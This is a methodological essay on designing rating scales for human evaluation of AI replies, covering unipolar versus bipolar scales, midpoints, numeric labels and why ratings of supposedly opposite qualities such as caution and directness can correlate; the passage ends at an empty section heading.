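"Not cautious" is the negation of "cautious" and means only that caution is absent. "Reckless" is an opposite of "cautious" because it names the other end of the same dimension. "Direct" is neither a negation nor an opposite, since a reply that firmly advises against ibuprofen in one sentence is both cautious and direct.

Karapanos and Martens (2008), in *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique*, make the same distinction for scales that measure how people experience products. Their examples are practical–impractical for negation, professional–amateurish for opposition, and easy–powerful for a pair that is neither. They argue that pairs like easy–powerful, which they call "non-contiguous", distort ratings because the two poles don't belong to one dimension. They also warn that raters may judge mostly by the pole that is more evident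 to them. On a scale from cautious to direct, one rater might in effect score caution and another directness.

Even ordinary opposites may not measure a single dimension. Karapanos and Martens had 14 people rate three product concepts on two negation pairs and two opposition pairs, and tested whether ratings of the positive and negative poles mirrored each other. For all four pairs, a two-dimensional model fitted better than a one-dimensional model, and the negation pairs did no better than the opposition pairs. The study was very small, though, and a single dimension still explained 75 to 90 per cent of the variation in ratings of each attribute. These results are a reason to check a pair of opposites before using it, but they don't justify abandoning all such pairs.

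Semantic differential scales, which the psychologist Charles Osgood developed in the 1950s, have opposed adjectives at their ends. Researchers still use them to rate machine-written text. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) started with about 40 adjective pairs for translations and 40 for summaries, and cut each set to about 20 after a trial. Then 350 people rated translations and 425 rated summaries, using sliders from 0 to 6. In the translation study, the opposite of "direct" was "ponderous", and ratings on that pair grouped with ratings on simple–complicated. Directness there meant ease of reading, not lack of caution. Raters of medical replies may understand the word in the same way unless the instructions define it.

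### What each form can separate

Suppose a rater scores four replies to the ibuprofen question on two unipolar scales, where 1 is "not at all" and 5 is "extremely":

| Reply | Caution | Directness | Directness minus caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't take ibuprofen, because it can raise your blood pressure. Ask a pharmacist about paracetamol." | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Only a doctor can judge this. Please make an appointment." | 5 | 2 | −3 |
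| "Yes, take two." | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| "People use all sorts of things for headaches." | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A single scale from cautious to direct records roughly the difference shown in the last column. It gives the same result for the first reply, which is probably the best of the four, and the last reply, which is useless. The team can't recover the two separate scores from this difference, which it could calculate anyway if it collected both.

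Changing the poles to "too cautious" and "too direct" doesn't solve this. The first reply now fits "about right", but no option fits the last, which is bad without being too cautious or too direct. A rater who has to answer will probably choose the midpoint for it too.

Two unipolar items avoid this problem but allow a different error. If a reply's friendly tone leads raters to add a point to both scores, the scores will overstate both its caution and its directness. A single bipolar item can't record that error, because a rating can't move towards both poles at once. Subtracting one unipolar score from the other also removes the error if both scores rose by the same amount. But the difference holds no more information than a bipolar item, and it contains the random error of two ratings.

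Asking the two questions at different times may help. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that ratings of different qualities are less correlated when raters judge them in separate tasks. Running separate tasks costs more, and lower correlation doesn't prove that the ratings are better, since some qualities really do occur together.

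### Qualities with an ideal in the middle

Length suits a bipolar scale because too short and too long are opposite faults, with the ideal length between them. A scale from "much too short" to "much too long", with "about right" in the middle, gives the team the information it needs. A unipolar verbosity score, like the one in HelpSteer2, measures how wordy a reply is but not whether it is too wordy for the question.

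A one-sided scale suits accuracy because a reply cannot be too accurate. A scale from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate" covers the whole range, and a midpoint of "about right" would make no sense.

Caution also has an ideal in the middle, at least for medical replies, which can send someone to a doctor for no reason or fail to mention a real danger. But a scale from "not cautious enough" to "too cautious" still measures a single quality, so it avoids the problem with "too direct" while letting raters report errors in either direction.

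A two-sided scale that runs from "much too cautious" to "not nearly cautious enough" measures the rater's ideal as well as the reply, because raters weigh the two faults differently. If half the raters choose one end and half choose the other, the average is "about right", which none of them believes. The team should therefore look at the spread of answers as well as the average. It also has to recode the scores before using them as a reward, so that the middle counts as best, because rewarding higher numbers would push the assistant towards one of the two faults.

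### Experiments on the wording of scales

Survey researchers have compared unipolar and bipolar scales by giving randomly chosen halves of a sample different versions of one question. Höhne and colleagues did so in March 2019 with 2,427 members of the German Internet Panel, which recruits from random samples of the population. The options were fully worded and had no numbers. The first two were identical in both versions. For the statement that employees need strong unions, the answers were:

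| Unipolar version | Share | Bipolar version | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| agree strongly | 11% | agree strongly | 12% |
| agree somewhat | 36% | agree somewhat | 47% |
| agree moderately | 36% | neither agree nor disagree | 20% |
| agree hardly | 14% | disagree somewhat | 18% |
| agree not at all | 4% | disagree strongly | 4% |

On the bipolar scale, respondents chose the top two options more often for all four statements analyzed, by 8 to 12 percentage points, and the middle option less often, by 3 to 16 points. Höhne and colleagues suggest that people may avoid answers that make them seem negative, which survey researchers call positivity bias, but they note that nobody has tested this explanation. Some of the shift may involve no bias, because a person who agrees moderately can pick the middle option on the unipolar scale, but the closest option on the bipolar scale is "agree somewhat".

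The researchers also modelled the attitude behind the answers. The four statements were related to that attitude in the same way on both scales, so correlations can be compared between the two versions. Averages can't, because people with the same attitude gave different answers depending on the version. For every statement, a model that assumed equal steps between the options fitted the unipolar data better than the bipolar data. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, its error was 0.023 to 0.097 for the unipolar scale and 0.141 to 0.266 for the bipolar one. Averaging scores also treats every step as equal, which is a practical reason to prefer the unipolar version.

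*Verbalization of Rating Scales Taking Account of Their Polarity* (Menold, 2023, *Field Methods*) reports randomised experiments that varied the polarity of seven-category scales and the wording of their midpoints. The participants came from a German online panel that was not a random sample of the population. The bipolar scales produced more positivity bias and more acquiescence than the unipolar ones. When the midpoint didn't fit the polarity, reliability and validity tended to be lower and the steps between options less even. A unipolar scale with "neither agree nor disagree" in the middle has this mismatch, because it places a zero point halfway between no agreement and full agreement.

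Menold's earlier paper, *Response Bias and Reliability in Verbal Agreement Rating Scales* (2019), compared scales that run from the opposite of "agree" ("disagree") to "agree" with scales that run from its negation ("do not agree") to "agree". It included one experiment with seven options and one with five, and it too found lower reliability where the midpoint didn't match.

Experiments on midpoints have produced conflicting results. Höhne and Krebs (2020), in *Mismatching middle options*, gave 1,641 smartphone users a unipolar agreement scale with either "agree moderately" or "partly/partly" in the middle. Reliability was almost the same (0.80 and 0.81), and the overall distribution of answers differed clearly for only one of five questions. The mismatched midpoint, "partly/partly", produced slightly more agreement on average. One possible reason for the conflict with Menold's results is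 that "partly/partly" can be read as a medium amount, whereas "neither/nor", which Höhne and Krebs didn't test, can't. Matching the midpoint to the scale takes no extra work, so a team can do it before the conflict is resolved.

### How numbers change the meaning of words

The numbers beside the options can make a one-sided scale look two-sided. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a 1988 survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone saw an 11-step ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", but the steps were numbered 0 to 10 for some people and −5 to +5 for the others.

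Thirty-four per cent chose the midpoint or a lower step on the ladder from 0 to 10, compared with 13 per cent on the ladder from −5 to +5. After the researchers converted both ladders to the same units, the average was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

Schwarz and colleagues explain this by how respondents interpret the lowest step. Next to a 0, they take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success. Next to a −5, they take the same words to mean outright failure, which fewer people recognise in their own lives.

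A further experiment with 22 students makes it unlikely that a dislike of giving oneself a negative score is the whole explanation. Each student read another person's answer about satisfaction with their health, either 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 or the equivalent step, −4, on a scale from −5 to +5. Students who saw the −4 guessed that the person had been to the doctor 2.2 times in the past month, compared with 1.0 for students who saw the 1. They had no reason to protect their own image, so the number must have affected how they read the answer.

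The effect also appears when people judge others. In *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994), people in Mannheim and Heidelberg rated six politicians on the same two sets of numbers, 299 of them by telephone and 138 by post. All six politicians got more favourable ratings on the scale with negative numbers. The result was the same by telephone, where nobody saw the scale.

Dobrovoljc, Jerebic and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to teaching in *Primerjava bipolarnih in unipolarnih ocenjevalnih lestvic v študentskih evalvacijah poučevanja*. They had 80 students at the University of Maribor in Slovenia evaluate a mathematics course. All the students chose from options running from "very bad" to "very good", but these were numbered from 1 to 5 for 39 students and from −2 to +2, as in the university's official survey, for the other 41. The table converts both groups' ratings to a scale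 from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Top score, 1 to 5 | Top score, −2 to +2 | Standard deviation, 1 to 5 | Standard deviation, −2 to +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching is interesting and clear | 44% | 76% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Teacher encourages and advises students | 51% | 71% | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Teacher is available and responsive | 77% | 78% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Students gain the expected knowledge | 44% | 66% | 0.66 | 0.59 |

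The scale with negative numbers received more top scores on three of the four statements. This is a ceiling effect, in which answers bunch at the top and leave no room to record anything better. The exception was the statement about availability, which students can observe fairly objectively. Scores also varied slightly less on the scale with negative numbers.

These results are weaker than the paper suggests. It reports a medium-sized effect for all four statements, but its averages and standard deviations imply standardised differences of 0.59, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.45. The groups also differed on a control question that both answered on the scale from 1 to 5, where 59 per cent of the group with negative numbers gave the top score, compared with 44 per cent of the other group. Chance could explain that gap, but it could also explain part of the gap between the scales. Everyone rated the same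 course, so the spread of scores reflects disagreement between students and can't show which scale better separates good courses from bad ones. A team comparing AI replies would want to know which scale better separates good replies from bad ones.

### How far these results apply to AI responses

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters of AI responses to a one-sided or a two-sided version of the same question. The nearest evidence concerns other features of the rating form. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), participants in a pilot found a five-point scale more confusing for the style of a reply than for its content, so the researchers cut the style scale to three levels. They also tried graded scores and comparisons for whether a reply was reasonable before settling on a yes-or-no question. The pilot suggests that the best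 form depends on the quality being rated.

The effect of numbers seems the most likely to carry over to ratings of AI responses. It appears to come from how people read a scale, and it occurred when they rated themselves, judged politicians and interpreted a stranger's answers. Positivity bias is less certain to carry over. Dobrovoljc and colleagues suggest that students avoid negative numbers partly because they don't want to harm the teacher, and raters may not feel that way about a chatbot. Repetitive labelling might make raters less sensitive to the wording, or it might make them keep their first interpretation. The result for teacher availability gives some reason to expect smaller effects when raters judge something they can check, such as whether a reply names an alternative drug, than when they judge whether it was too cautious.

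How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. A bipolar scale that raised every score equally wouldn't affect a reward model trained on rankings. A ceiling effect does more damage, because good and excellent replies get the same score. Both affect release thresholds, so a team that requires an average safety score of 4 could pass an assistant on one scale and fail it on the other.

Models that act as judges can also answer opposite questions inconsistently. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models whether they approved of an action in a moral dilemma and, separately, whether they opposed it. The models often gave the same answer to both questions. Huang also had them rate the action and its alternative separately on unipolar scales, from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, and subtracted one rating from the other. The differences varied much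 less with the wording than the yes-or-no answers did. The study didn't test bipolar scales, so it supports using two separate ratings but doesn't show that they work better than a single bipolar one.

### Graded comparisons are bipolar too

A question with options from "A is much better" to "B is much better" is a bipolar scale with one reply at each end. Positivity bias should affect ratings less here, since neither end is the favourable one. The midpoint is still ambiguous, because "about the same" can mean that both replies are good, that both are bad, or that they have different faults that cancel out.

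If the options run from −3 for A to +3 for B, the minus sign may make A look like the worse reply. Numbering them 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3, or leaving out the numbers, avoids this. Meta's form for Llama 2 used a unipolar scale instead of a bipolar one, asking separately how much better the chosen reply was. But its lowest option, "negligibly better/unsure", combined a small difference with doubt, as a vague midpoint does.

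A graded comparison can also repeat the mistake of treating caution and directness as opposites. On a scale from "A is more cautious" to "A is more direct", raters cannot record that A is both more cautious and more direct than B. They can if each quality has its own question.

### A decision procedure

*Response scale characteristics*, the Sociometric Research Foundation's guide to questionnaire design, lists whether a scale is one-sided or two-sided separately from whether that matches the concept being measured. It therefore makes sense to work out whether the quality being rated is one-sided or two-sided before writing the response options.

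1. Describe a reply that has none of the quality. If "not cautious" is enough, use a unipolar scale. If the description needs a new word, such as "reckless", decide whether that belongs on the same scale.
2. For any pair of supposed opposites, try to write one reply that has both qualities and one that has neither. If you can, as with caution and directness, ask about each quality separately.
3. Decide whether you want to know how much of the quality there is or whether the amount is right. For the amount, use "not at all" to "extremely". For a quality with an ideal in the middle, use "far too little" to "far too much" of that one quality.
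4. Ask about the quality itself instead of asking for agreement with a statement, unless you need to match an older questionnaire.
5. Make the midpoint fit the scale. Use "moderately" for a unipolar scale and "about right" for a scale from too little to too much. If the poles are true opposites, choose between "neither" and "partly" according to what you mean.
6. Leave out the numbers or make them fit as well. Schwarz and colleagues recommend zero and positive numbers for a single quality, and negative to positive numbers for opposites. For a scale from too little to too much, words alone are probably safer, because a minus sign could make one fault look worse than the other.
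7. Keep the polarity the same in every language. Schick (2026) notes that translated scales should ideally keep the measurement properties of the original. In 2012 the International Social Survey Programme, which runs the same questionnaire in many countries, used a bipolar agreement scale in its English source version and a unipolar scale with a "neither/nor" midpoint in German.
8. Don't pool scores from the two types of scale or compare their averages. If you have to change the scale during a project, have randomly chosen raters score some of the same replies on each version first.

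Following these steps, the medical team would write one unipolar item for caution and another for directness, and briefly define each. If the team also wants to know whether the assistant is too cautious, it can add an item that runs from "far too little caution" to "far too much caution". The trial set should include a reply that is both cautious and direct and one that is neither, since a single scale would not distinguish them.

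## Why ratings of opposite qualities can rise together

Suppose the medical team gives raters one unipolar scale for caution and another for directness. Many people would expect the two scores to move in opposite directions. Instead the correlation comes out at +0.17, so replies with higher caution scores also tend to get slightly higher directness scores. (A correlation of −1 means that one score falls in exact proportion as the other rises, 0 means no linear relationship, and +1 means that they rise together exactly.)

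Caution and directness are probably separate qualities, since a reply can easily have both. But the correlation of +0.17 doesn't prove it, because ratings of perfect opposites can also correlate at that level. Random error and scales that start at zero both weaken a negative correlation, and a bias that affects both scores can turn it positive.

### Scales that start at zero

Scales that start at zero can weaken the negative correlation between ratings of true opposites, such as recklessness and caution, even when raters make no mistakes. For example, five replies might be at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line from reckless to cautious. On a caution scale that starts at zero, they score 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. On a similar recklessness scale, they score 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only −0.56, because each scale gives zero to replies with different scores on the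 other.

For a large set of replies that follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, we can work out the correlation exactly. If $z$ is a reply's position on the line, its two scores are

$$C = \max(z, 0) \qquad\qquad R = \max(-z, 0)$$

1. The average of each score is $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399.
2. The average of $z^2$ is 1, and each score accounts for half of it, so the average squared score is 1/2. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is the average square minus the squared average: $1/2 - 1/(2\pi)$, or about 0.341.
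3. One of the two scores is always zero, so their product is always zero. Their covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages: $0 - 1/(2\pi)$, or about −0.159.
4. The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance:

$$\frac{-1/(2\pi)}{1/2 - 1/(2\pi)} = -\frac{1}{\pi - 1} \approx -0.467$$

The result depends on where each scale starts. Some raters might give a neutral reply a 2 on both scales, so that the scales overlap. Others might save scores above zero for clear cases, which leaves a gap in the middle where both scores are zero. The same calculation then gives:

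| Position of the two scales | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Both cover the whole line | −1 |
| They overlap by one standard deviation | −0.76 |
| They meet at a point | −0.47 |
| A gap of one standard deviation separates them | −0.23 |
| A gap of two standard deviations separates them | −0.10 |

Psychologists encountered this problem in a long dispute over whether good and bad moods are opposites or independent. In *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, Russell and Carroll (1999) argue that researchers were wrong to assume that opposites must show one fixed correlation, because the expected value depends on the response format, the items and the time frame. In *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, Yik (2007) treats any observed correlation between −0.47 and −1 as highly consistent with opposites. In *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect*, Carroll, Yik and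 colleagues contest the rival view that weak correlations between good and bad feelings are a basic principle of emotion. Even Watson and Tellegen (1999), who dispute some of Russell and Carroll's other conclusions, accept in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect* that a strictly unipolar format can hide the opposition between certain moods.

"Consistent with" is weaker than "evidence for", though. Two separate qualities that often exclude each other could also correlate at −0.5.

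The time frame of a rating matters for AI responses too. Someone who was happy on Monday and sad on Tuesday can truthfully report both for the week. Similarly, an assistant can be reckless in its second answer and cautious in its eighth, so a rater judging the whole conversation can truthfully give it high scores for both recklessness and caution. Ratings of single replies are a better test of whether two qualities exclude each other.

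### Random error

Feldman Barrett and Russell repeat an older warning that the correlation between two sets of scores need not equal the correlation between the qualities behind them. When the errors in the two scores are unrelated, a simple formula connects the two correlations:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_X \times \text{reliability}_Y}$$

If the true correlation is −1 and each scale has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation is −0.5. If the scales also start at zero and meet at that point, the same unreliability weakens the correlation from −0.467 to −0.23.

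Ratings of AI responses often have low reliability. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the combined human ratings of a single reply had a reliability of 0.43 for guardedness and 0.25 for boldness. Averages for whole models were more reliable, at 0.62 and 0.50. So even if guardedness and boldness were perfect opposites, we should expect their ratings to correlate at only −0.33 across replies and −0.56 across models.

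A team can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. This correction requires the errors on the two scales to be unrelated, which the team can't assume when the same person fills in both scales on the same screen.

### A bias that raises both scores

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that directness is simply the reverse of caution. Write $q$ for a reply's true caution, $h$ for anything that moves both scores in the same direction, and $e$ for random error:

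$$X = q + h + e_X \qquad\qquad Y = -q + h + e_Y$$

$X$ is the caution score and $Y$ the directness score. If $q$, $h$ and the errors are unrelated, and both errors have the same variance, then

$$\text{correlation}(X, Y) = \frac{\text{var}(h) - \text{var}(q)}{\text{var}(h) + \text{var}(q) + \text{var}(e)}$$

If the variances are 1.5 for $h$, 1 for $q$ and 0.5 for the error, the correlation is (1.5 − 1)/3, or +0.17, which is the medical team's result. Without $h$, the correlation would be −1/1.5, or −0.67.

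The sign of the correlation depends only on whether $h$ or $q$ varies more. Random error moves the correlation towards zero but can't change its sign. If the team tests only replies from one well-behaved assistant, those replies may hardly differ in caution, which lowers the variance of $q$. If that variance falls to 0.25 and the bias stays the same, the correlation rises to +0.56.

As with a single score, averaging over more raters removes individual habits and random error but not a shared bias. The correlation therefore moves towards −1 if $h$ comes from individual habits, but rises from +0.17 towards +0.20 if every rater has the same bias.

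Green, Goldman and Salovey (1993) made the best-known attempt to remove both kinds of error, in *Measurement Error Masks Bipolarity in Affect Ratings*. They asked people about the same moods in several response formats and used a statistical model to separate the moods from random error and from answering habits tied to a format. In their first study, the underlying positive and negative moods correlated at −0.84. That figure depends on the model's assumptions about the errors, but Russell and Carroll also found little evidence that positive and negative moods are independent after they allowed for error and response format.

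Subtracting one score from the other removes a bias that affects both equally:

$$X - Y = 2q + e_X - e_Y$$

With the same variances as before, true caution accounts for 80 per cent of the variance in this difference, compared with 33 per cent in either score alone. But if a friendly tone raises only the caution score, $h$ remains in the difference and true caution's share falls to 62 per cent. Subtracting the scores also makes sense only if the two qualities are true opposites.

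For true opposites, $q$ cancels out when the two scores are added, leaving $2h$ plus random error. If this sum rises with the length of the reply or differs greatly between raters, that suggests where $h$ comes from.

### Where the shared part comes from

Acquiescence, leniency, halo and real differences between the replies can all produce $h$. Their effects differ when one of the qualities is a fault, such as recklessness.

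| Source | Example | Two desirable qualities | One desirable and one undesirable quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | A rater agrees with most statements | raises the correlation | raises the correlation |
| Leniency | A rater uses high numbers on every scale | raises the correlation | raises the correlation |
| Halo | A rater likes a reply, so rates all its qualities favourably | raises the correlation | makes the correlation more negative |
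| Real co-occurrence | A longer reply contains more of everything | raises the correlation | raises the correlation |

Acquiescence and leniency affect the correlation only because raters differ in them. If every rater added one point to every score, the averages would rise and the correlation would stay the same. "Lenient" can also mean generous to the assistant rather than inclined to give high scores. A rater who is lenient in this sense would give high caution scores and low recklessness scores, which has the same effect as halo.

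When one quality is a merit and the other a fault, a good overall impression raises one score and lowers the other. In the equation, $Y$ becomes $-q - h + e_Y$, and with the same variances the correlation is (−1 − 1.5)/3, or −0.83. Without the halo it would be −0.67. A strong negative correlation can therefore also be an artefact, because the raters' general liking makes the two qualities look more opposed.

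The ideal level of caution lies between too little and too much. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, studied a similar quality, approval of the user's view. They had a model write replies to people in conflicts, at five levels from criticising the user's view to glorifying it, and collected about 1,000 valid questionnaires. Trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell as the replies became more approving. If caution follows a similar curve, halo could raise the caution scores of replies that warn too little and lower those of replies that warn too much. The correlation would then depend on which kind of reply the team collected.

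Ratings of opposite qualities can rise together without any rating error, because a response can contain more of both. A 300-word answer about ibuprofen has room for a warning about blood pressure, a recommendation to see a pharmacist and a plain "don't take it", while a 20-word answer may have room for only one of these. Raters who correctly notice more warnings and more direct advice in the long answer will score it higher on both.

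### Reversed items

The usual check for acquiescence is to include a reversed item, which describes the opposite of the quality being measured. On a five-point agreement scale, the team might use "This reply is cautious" and "This reply is reckless", then recode the second answer by subtracting it from 6. Suppose a rater's real opinions are 4 on the first statement and 2 on the second, but the rater adds a point to every answer. The answers are then 5 and 3, the second is recoded as 3, and the average is 4, which matches the rater's real opinion. If both statements had described caution, the average would have been 5.

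*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* shows how large this effect can be when models answer questionnaires about themselves. On the extraversion items of a standard personality test, the gap between the forward and reversed items was 0.635 points on a five-point scale. Reliability was 0.167 for the full set of items and 0.932 for the forward items alone. The higher figure doesn't show that the forward items measure extraversion well, because a habit of agreeing raises the scores on all of them together, which also raises the reliability statistic.

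*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear result for AI responses. In the study, 7,434 people in the United States each read four AI replies on political issues and rated their agreement with seven statements about each reply or the model behind it. Among the five statements about the reply, only "This AI response is biased against my view" was reversed. After recoding, it correlated positively with statements such as "This AI response is fair", but more weakly than the others did. Stray and colleagues attribute the weaker correlation to the extra mental effort that reversed questions require.

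Acquiescence would also explain it, because a habit of agreeing strengthens the correlations between forward items and weakens their correlation with a recoded one. The content of the statement would explain it too, because a reply can be unfair without being biased against the particular person reading it. The team can't tell these explanations apart with a single reversed statement. They would need to ask about fairness in both directions, for example with "fair" and "unfair".

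Stray and colleagues also take the positive correlations as a sign that all the statements measure one underlying opinion. Acquiescence and halo could produce the same pattern, but they can't fully explain the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval from the conservative side was 0.74 for replies that argued its case and 0.47 for replies that argued the liberal case, so people were responding strongly to what they read. Ratings of different statements also changed by different amounts. When a reply was balanced instead of taking the reader's side, average approval fell from 0.74 to 0.68 on the conservative side and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the liberal side, but perceived fairness fell by no more than 2 per cent.

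### When a reversed item looks like a second quality

Reversed items can cause errors of their own, and *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) describes three ways this happens. Careless respondents settle into a pattern of answering after the first few questions and don't notice when an item is reversed. Careful respondents may not see the reversed wording as the opposite of the original. People with a neutral opinion may reasonably agree with both versions. The paper cites research in which careless answers from 10 per cent of respondents were enough to distort the apparent structure of a questionnaire.

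Even a few raters who give the same answer to opposite items can weaken the negative correlation between those items. Suppose two items are perfect opposites, and the answers centre on the midpoint. If nine raters in ten answer correctly and the tenth gives the same answer to both items, the correlation is −0.9 + 0.1, or −0.8, instead of −1. Factor analysis, which groups items by how strongly they correlate, may then put the forward items in one group and the reversed items in another.

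Researchers often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire meant to have a single dimension, from distrust to trust. One analysis found that its items fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, and later preliminary results from Scharowski and Perrig suggest the same.

Researchers who treat trust and distrust as separate qualities cite several kinds of evidence. Distrust seems to involve stronger and more negative emotions than trust, and brain imaging links the two to different areas of the brain. Attitudes can also be ambivalent, as with smokers who both like and dislike cigarettes. A person might also trust a language model to write an email but not to write code. Critics reply that researchers who claim to study distrust have often just reversed a measure of trust. Scharowski and Perrig leave the question open.

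A single scale from distrust to trust could record that someone trusts a model with email but distrusts it with code, if researchers asked about each task separately. The example is therefore weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. To show that they are, researchers would have to find people who both trust and distrust the model on the same task.

The grouping of the items is also weak evidence that trust and distrust are separate qualities, because all the distrust items in such a questionnaire tend to be the reversed ones. Either the wording or the content could produce the two groups. A better questionnaire would include both forward and negated statements about trust and about distrust. If "The system is not deceptive" groups with "The system is deceptive", that is some evidence that distrust is a separate quality. If it groups with the other negated statements,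 the wording is the more likely cause.

### Sycophancy and its parts

Ratings of qualities that people judge in opposite ways can also rise together. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), people read a conversation between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a set of statements. In the two later studies with human raters, 291 and 295 people judged chatbots instructed either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. The final scale has eight items in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement.

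The groups correlated with each other but related differently to other judgements. Each cell below gives the correlation from the first study, then the second. "Social attraction" covers statements such as "I think B could be a friend of mine".

| | Empathy | Trust | Social attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.02, 0.05 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.20, −0.27 |
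| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 |

Ratings of obsequiousness and excitement correlated at +0.32 in both studies. A halo effect should have pushed the two scores apart, because people liked and trusted chatbots they found excited but disliked and distrusted those they found obsequious. Something else must therefore have raised the two scores together.

Part of the correlation reflected a real difference between the chatbots. Those instructed to flatter scored higher on both qualities, by 1.65 points for obsequiousness and 0.42 for excitement in the first study. Based on the published averages and spreads, this difference alone would produce a correlation of about 0.15 in the first study and 0.13 in the second, a little under half of the total. The rest could come from smaller differences between the conversations or from acquiescence. Each person rated only one conversation,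 so the data can't separate the two.

The overall sycophancy score correlated with trust at only −0.08 and −0.11, because the positive relationship for excitement offset the negative one for obsequiousness. Reporting only the overall score would have hidden both relationships.

The scale has two reversed items, "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions", both in the uncritical agreement group. They correlated with each other more strongly than membership in that group could explain. Rehani and colleagues attribute this to the items' similar meaning, which is plausible, but their shared reversed wording could also contribute. Yu and Rau's six-item sycophancy scale has no reversed items, so a person who agrees with every statement, whatever it says, would rate any assistant as very sycophantic.

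### Tracing the cause in a set of ratings

The medical team can test for each source of $h$ if at least two raters score every reply on both scales and each rater scores many replies. Suppose the variance of 1.5 consists of 0.6 from raters' habits (acquiescence and leniency), 0.4 from each rater's personal impression of a reply, and 0.5 from length. With true opposites, each step below removes one part:

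| Step | What it removes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Use the raw scores | nothing | +0.17 |
| Subtract each rater's average on each scale | acquiescence and leniency | −0.04 |
| Pair one rater's caution score with another rater's directness score | the link created by one person's impression | −0.21 |
| Remove the part of each score that length predicts | real co-occurrence due to length | −0.53 |
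| Correct for the remaining unreliability | random error and personal impressions within each score | −1 |

With real data, the final correlation won't be exactly −1. None of the steps would remove a floor effect in the scales or a bias that all raters share and that is unrelated to length. If the final correlation is close to zero, the two qualities may be separate, or such a bias may still be present.

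The team can also check whether raters' average caution and directness scores are correlated. If replies are assigned at random, raters should see similar sets, so raters who average higher on both scales must differ from the others mainly in their rating habits. The two most important habits are acquiescence, which is a tendency to agree with any statement, and generosity. A reversed item, such as one asking whether a reply is reckless, distinguishes them because an acquiescent rater will agree that replies are both reckless and cautious, while a generous rater won't.

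Showing each rater both the forward and reversed versions of every statement takes time. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, each rater saw only one version, chosen at random. With many raters, acquiescence then largely cancels out in a reply's average rating, though individual ratings become noisier.

To control for length, the team predicts each score from word count, then correlates the parts of the scores that word count doesn't predict. In the same study, this mattered more for model judges, whose verbosity scores correlated with word count at 0.87, than for people, whose scores correlated with it at 0.44. But length doesn't explain every agreement between ratings. The correlation between people's and model judges' responsiveness scores was 0.59 before controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks, and 0.58 after.

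Controlling for length can also remove some real differences in caution, because cautious replies are often longer due to the warnings they contain. It is safer to report the correlation with and without the adjustment, and to include a few replies of equal length that differ in caution.

### When the two qualities really are separate

Some pairs of scales have names that sound like opposites but measure different things. Feldman Barrett and Russell note that the two scales of a widely used mood questionnaire, the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule, give largely independent scores. Positive affect means feeling pleasant and highly activated, as when excited, and negative affect means feeling unpleasant and highly activated, as when nervous. Pleasantness takes the place of $q$ in the equation, and activation takes the place of $h$. If pleasantness and activation vary equally, the correlation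 between the two scales is zero. But activation is part of what both scales were meant to measure, so it would be a mistake to remove it as a bias.

The equation is the same for a bias and for a real common component, so correlations alone can't distinguish them. Correlations also depend on how the qualities are defined. When the 25 models described themselves in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, guardedness and boldness correlated at only −0.08. Boldness there meant being original, confident and opinionated, and guardedness meant being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests, so a model can plausibly be both. However, these self-descriptions barely matched how people rated the models' behaviour, so they are weak evidence of whether raters would separate the two qualities.

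The team could test whether raters separate caution from directness by changing one quality in a reply and checking the score for the other. It might add "because it can raise your blood pressure, and ask a pharmacist about paracetamol" to the reply "Don't take ibuprofen", and have different raters score each version. If caution and directness were true opposites, a higher caution score would have to come with a lower directness score. If the caution score rises and the directness score stays the same, the raters can separate the two qualities.

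If both scores rise, the team needs one more version of the reply to find out why. This version replaces the added explanation with a friendly sentence of similar length that contains no warning or advice. If it also raises both scores, raters are probably rewarding tone or length. If it doesn't, the explanation may have made the reply both more cautious and more direct.

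## Rating several qualities without letting one colour the rest

The medical team also wants to know whether its assistant's replies are accurate and friendly, so raters now score each reply for caution, directness, accuracy and friendliness. In the first batch, the friendlier replies also get higher accuracy scores. Those replies may really be more accurate, since a model that writes warmly may also make fewer mistakes about drugs. Or raters may like a friendly reply and score its accuracy more generously, which would be a halo effect.

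### Where the idea comes from

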